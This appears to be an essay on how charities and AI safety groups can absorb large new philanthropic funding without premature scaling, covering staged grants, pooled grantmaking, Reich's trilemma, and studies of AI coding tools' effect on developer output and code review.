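The recorded harm did not come mainly from managers and meetings in any of the five cases. CEA spread its attention too thinly, PlayPumps expanded too early, and No Lean Season's officers had the wrong incentives. No Lean Season, a loan programme, fits the critics' account of hierarchy best, because the trouble began when the people who understood its purpose no longer supervised the lending closely.

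Repeating a standard task does not by itself make growth safe for a charity. AMF succeeded this way, but PlayPumps and No Lean Season also repeated a standard task and did not succeed. A net protects a sleeping child in much the same way in Guinea as in the Congo, whereas a pump's output depended on the depth of the water and the number of children nearby, and a loan helped only if an officer found the right household. At CEA, almost every project, from choosing grants to handling complaints, required its own kind of judgement.

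The charities also differed in how soon they could notice a failure. AMF's monitors can count the nets above people's beds. No Lean Season's own records showed about 41% of eligible households migrating with a loan in 2018, the same as in 2008, so a manager who relied on them would have concluded that the programme worked as well as ever. The problem showed up only in the comparison with villages that got no loans. Most research groups have neither a direct count like AMF's nor a comparison group.

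An organisation can turn down money more easily if it knows how much it needs. MSF could estimate how many patients it would treat, and AMF can count the nets a country lacks. Redwood had no comparable figure when it planned its expansion in 2021.

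## Whether teams and funders can avoid the harm

A team that doesn't know how much money it can use well can leave some unspent, and a donor can spread payments over time. Large funding doesn't inevitably slow an organisation, since the Against Malaria Foundation and METR both took in very large sums without any obvious slowdown. It is less clear that an ordinary team could do as well, and every proposed remedy takes time, money or attention.

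### Saving most of the gift

Suppose a team with a steady income of $1 million a year receives a one-off gift of $3 million. If it doubles its spending, the gift lasts three years, and then the team has to find another $1 million a year or lay off about half its staff. If it spends an extra $300,000 a year, the gift lasts ten years, and the team can hire up to three people, one at a time, and stop if the second adds little.

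Most of MacKenzie Scott's recipients did something like this, and few of their leaders reported serious trouble, though they were assessing their own organizations. Savings also funded MIRI's change of strategy. But savings can just as easily fund years of a bad plan, so a reserve protects a team only if its leaders are willing to drop a plan that isn't working.

Saving also delays the work. Suppose AI safety work loses 20% of its value each year because companies and governments will already have made more of the important decisions. Money spent evenly over three years then keeps 81% of its value on average, and money spent over ten years keeps 45%. A team that spends over ten years would have to achieve about 82% more per dollar to make up the difference. If the work loses only 5% a year, that team needs to achieve only about 18% more. A malaria charity and an AI safety group could therefore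 reasonably make opposite choices about the same gift.

### Paying in stages

With a staged grant, the funder rather than the team holds the reserve. The funder pays for a small test first, and for expansion only if the test goes well.

Suppose an expansion costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of producing work worth $20 million and a 60% chance of producing nothing. A funder who pays for it outright loses $2 million on average. If a $1 million test could show whether the approach works, the funder would gain $3 million on average, because it would never pay for a failed expansion. If the test is wrong one time in five, the average gain falls to $1 million.

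A bad test for renewing a grant can therefore remove most of the benefit. In Asterisk's discussion, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich criticized funders who give a grantee one year, demand measurable results, and refuse a second grant if there are none. He thinks this wastes philanthropy's main advantage, its ability to make risky bets over a long time. The Howard Hughes biologists, whose first review was lenient, did their best work after four or five years. A better test for a research team is whether it has learned enough to know whom to hire next, which it might have done by showing that its first idea was wrong.

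Conditions are also hard to enforce. The No Lean Season program increased its lending after a failed trial, although one of its funders had intended the program's growth to depend on the result.

In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced Launchpad Funds, new grantmaking funds in global health and related fields. They are the clearest recent example of staged funding. A founder can get $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years to work out a strategy, and a fund that is ready to operate can get $10 million to $50 million or more over up to three years. This lets a founder plan before hiring many people. But at both stages Coefficient Giving will favour funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors, so applicants have a reason to promise growth before they know whether it makes sense.

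### Separate teams with a shared office

An organisation can also grow by adding small teams that each have their own leader and purpose but share accountants, lawyers and HR staff. The Centre for Effective Altruism moved towards this arrangement in 2020, and the projects it separated seemed to improve.

*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a post on the movement's forum, supports spending more on staff who handle finance, personnel and general management. Its writer manages a fund that helps global health charities expand, and thinks many of them neglect these areas to keep costs low. Founders end up running the organisation, raising money and planning strategy at the same time. The writer also warns that once a charity has about 100 people, its founders no longer know everyone and need a monitoring system to find out what is happening in the field. No Lean Season's experience with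 its loan officers supports this warning.

Organisations that share a host also share risks, as those under Effective Ventures found when it had to repay its FTX money. A host can also slow down the teams it houses, as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy did with the Future of Humanity Institute. Before joining a host, small teams should probably find out how quickly it can hire someone and pay an invoice.

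A spin-out goes further and makes the project a separate organisation. METR left ARC this way, and the Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team left Oxford. Both did well, but strong projects are more likely to get the chance to leave, so their success is weak evidence of how an average one would do. The new organisation also needs a board, its own fundraising and someone to run the payroll. That is a lot to take on for a team of five, or for two projects that borrow each other's staff every week. A spin-out is easier to justify for a project with its own leader and a couple of years' funding.

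### Many grantmakers instead of one

A donor can keep teams small by spreading its money across many of them. But someone still has to choose the teams, and one funder's mistakes then affect the whole field.

Suppose a funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects. If three funders make that mistake independently, a good project that applies to all of them has a 2.7% chance of getting nothing. If they all rely on the same advisers, the chance may still be close to 30%. Adding funders also makes it easier for bad projects to get money. If each funder accepts 10% of bad projects, a bad project that applies to three independent funders has a 27% chance of being funded. Most bad projects only waste money, but some could do serious harm, so it makes sense to let several people approve grants independently and have a shared check for that harm.

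Funders have tried both regranting and open calls. The FTX Future Fund's regrantors worked fast, but FTX failed before anyone could learn much about their results. Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge gave money to other grantmakers. Longterm Wiki's *Development Innovation Ventures* records $45 million for one of them in January 2023, almost all of it paid to the US government's aid agency, USAID, which the government dismantled in 2025. An independent grantmaker may therefore still depend heavily on its host. Open calls are cheaper than regranting. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* describes one for groups that encourage effective giving, which drew about 40 applications, led to 11 grants, and found organisations the funder wouldn't otherwise have seen.

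Warren Weaver's record at the Rockefeller Foundation is a good historical argument against spreading money widely. According to FreakTakes, a newsletter about the history of research, Weaver ran the foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 and for about two decades put roughly 80% of its budget into a field so new that it had no name until he called it molecular biology. Many key experiments barely worked in the first five years. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of which went to people the foundation had funded, on average about twenty years earlier.

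Weaver is famous because the field he backed succeeded, and a funder who spent twenty years on a field that failed would be much harder to find. Weaver also supported the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and FreakTakes argues that he wasn't just lucky twice, because he spotted the rise of computing too. Whether or not he was lucky, Weaver concentrated on one field and funded many scientists within it. A donor could do the same by giving several small AI safety groups long-term money to work on related problems, without making any of them large.

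### Reich's trilemma

Making many small grants takes staff time because someone has to read the applications. This is behind the trilemma that Reich described, in which donors want to give effectively, within their lifetimes and with a small staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. A small staff can choose carefully if it gives slowly, but the donor may die before the money is spent. If it gives quickly, it will usually choose worse grants. Giving both quickly and well normally requires hiring more staff.

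Rough figures suggest how many people a large funder needs. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*) and had about 180 staff by the following July, or about $5.6 million per employee. At that rate, a donor who wanted to give away $100 billion over twenty years would need almost 900 people. The Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year with one or two thousand employees, or $4.5 million to $9 million each. The two organisations do different work, but these figures don't suggest that a very large funder needs far fewer people per dollar.

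Reich suggests two ways out. One is GiveDirectly, which can hand out large sums because it gives cash to poor households and doesn't have to judge anyone's research plan. AI safety has nothing comparable. The other is to pool money in organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which choose grants for several donors. (Reich was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy became independent, and Coefficient Giving helps pay for Asterisk.)

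Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz planned from the start to share their grantmaking organisation with other donors. Tuna explained in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre for the study of philanthropy, that their foundation, Good Ventures, worked with GiveWell to create a separate project instead of hiring its own staff. That project became Coefficient Giving, which directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

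Pooling donors' grantmaking in one organisation removes some bureaucracy and moves the rest to the funder. Suppose five donors each employ 30 people to assess the same AI safety groups. One shared organisation might need 100 people instead of 150, and each group could write one application instead of five. The shared funder would still have its own managers, hiring problems and approvals. Grantees benefit as long as the funder doesn't pass the work back to them through forms and long waits. Coefficient Giving's recent cuts to its approval steps suggest that a growing funder can avoid that, but the shortage of people to evaluate grants is still severe. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people in a round than it had planned.

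Money can also pass through several intermediaries. Much of the Against Malaria Foundation's record grant went from Good Ventures through Coefficient Giving and then GiveWell, each of which has to decide where its money should go. Another forum post, *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, argues that a funder's operations limit how much it can give away well, so sending more money to an intermediary doesn't necessarily lead to more good grants.

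Both of these intermediaries lowered their standards in 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that GiveWell used to require a grant to do eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark and now requires six. Coefficient Giving cut its own threshold, which uses a different benchmark, from 2,000 times to 1,000. A grant that barely qualifies can now do 25% less good per dollar at GiveWell and 50% less at Coefficient Giving. The lower thresholds show that pooling can't prevent diminishing returns, though they are a sensible response to having more money and don't mean that either staff has become worse at choosing.

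*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* favors having two funders the size of Coefficient Giving over one twice as big. A critic in the comments pointed out that its author runs an advisory firm that would benefit from this. The idea still has support if the two funders really do disagree with each other, because they would then be less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Buying computing power instead of hiring

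Money leads to more managers only if a team spends it on hiring. In 2026 a team could also buy computing power and use AI agents to write code, run experiments and draft reports. Coefficient Giving was encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets.

The best evidence on how much this helps comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews. The average rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of this increase reflects company-wide trends, and the paper's cautious estimate is that AI use raised each developer's output by 46%.

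By the end, the company was spending $856 per developer each month on its main AI tool, or about $10,000 a year. If a developer costs $100,000 a year, hiring enough people to get 46% more work would cost $46,000 per existing developer. AI therefore looks much cheaper than hiring, if the number of pull requests is a good measure of useful work. The researchers checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical change had become larger. They had no measure of what the extra code achieved.

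Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, because the company had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that any human reviewed dropped from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment dropped from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of changes also grew, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Automated reviewers made up for much of the lost human review. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, which is reassuring, though some flaws in code take years to appear.

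Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and followed the gains through to finished products. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools:

| What they counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
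| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The number of new apps also grew in most of the app stores studied, but people's total use of new apps didn't.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output and human effort replace each other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25, where zero would mean it can't at all. If AI's output and human effort matter equally at some stage of the work, that estimate gives

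Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is what the stage produces, A is the AI's output and H is human effort, and all three start at 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Increasing A tenfold raises Y by 26%, which is the most it can rise unless people also do more. The equal weights are an illustration, but the formula shows why a team might spend heavily on agents and still wait for the same two senior people to check everything.

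Having AI check the work may help less than hoped. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the amount of code, perhaps because the most overloaded teams are the ones that adopt it. A company called StrongDM instead tells its agents that humans must not review code at all. That removes the review queue but requires trusting the agents completely, which an AI safety group has particular reasons not to do.

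If a small research team using agents abandons its approach, it can stop paying for computing power the same day, whereas people it hired for the old approach may be unwilling or unable to do something else. These studies don't measure that advantage. Buying computing power is therefore a good way to avoid premature scaling, but a less reliable way to avoid dilution. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study worked on 50% more projects, and a leader who can start ten experiments in an afternoon still has limited time to think about the results.

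AI tools have improved since this evidence was gathered, in early 2026 and earlier, so the gains may now be larger. They should be largest where a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program with good tests. Deciding which problem a safety group should work on still takes human judgement.

### Preparing for the new money

By late 2026, funders had begun spending in anticipation of the AI wealth. GiveWell reports in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that it committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and that it was expanding its research staff to handle several times as much. Coefficient Giving hired a head of philanthropic advice in September to work with other major donors. Both were adding the staff who choose grants before most of the money arrived, which is a reasonable response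 to Reich's trilemma.

Coefficient Giving was also helping its grantees grow, and started Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious new safety organisations. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It also says it recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, more than the $36 million reported earlier in the press. The new recommendation comes to about $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024.

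The evidence about premature scaling makes these grants harder to defend. Redwood has experienced leaders and a settled line of research this time, which is the best reason to expect a different result. Resolution may have a leader with a clear plan, but it is new and has had no chance to learn how its staff work together. The danger would be smaller if Resolution kept much of the $160 million for computing power or later years. Coefficient Giving would answer that powerful AI may arrive within a few years, so a cautious plan could finish too late.

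The expected donations might also never come. Coefficient Giving estimates future money for global health by multiplying three uncertain numbers: the value of the AI shares, the fraction of that value donated soon, and the fraction of those donations that goes to global health. If each turns out to be half of what it expects, the total will be one eighth of what it expects. Coefficient Giving thinks a much larger total is as likely as a small one or nothing, and would rather act now and change course later. A funder backed by its own fortune can do that, but it is harder for a grantee that has signed leases and hired fifty people.

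Some charities were preparing in ways that would be useful even if the money never came. GiveDirectly sends cash to people's mobile phones, so one obstacle to reaching more people was that some households had no phone. Pollard reports that it raised investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each. This removes a known bottleneck in a standard task without GiveDirectly having to hire thousands of people before it knows how much it will receive. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expected new support but wasn't counting on a windfall. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and hoped that medium-sized donors would play a large part.

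Others were asking for money. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* says that employees of leading AI companies were getting up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. It advises charities to earn the approval of evaluators these donors already trust, and to prepare a costed plan for spending two or three times as much the next year. Writing such a plan makes a team think about managers and monitoring before it hires, but it also rewards teams for wanting to grow. The plan would be more useful if it also stated how much money the team would turn down.

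Anthropic had said little about which organisations its new fund would support. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, recommended existing effective nonprofits (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share*). Another forum post, *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, called instead for many new charities, an incubator to start them, and more organisations that pass grants on. Existing charities can usually take money sooner, and donors can examine their records. New charities may be the only way to get work done that nobody does yet. They can start small, but most will need several years before anyone can tell which deserve to grow.
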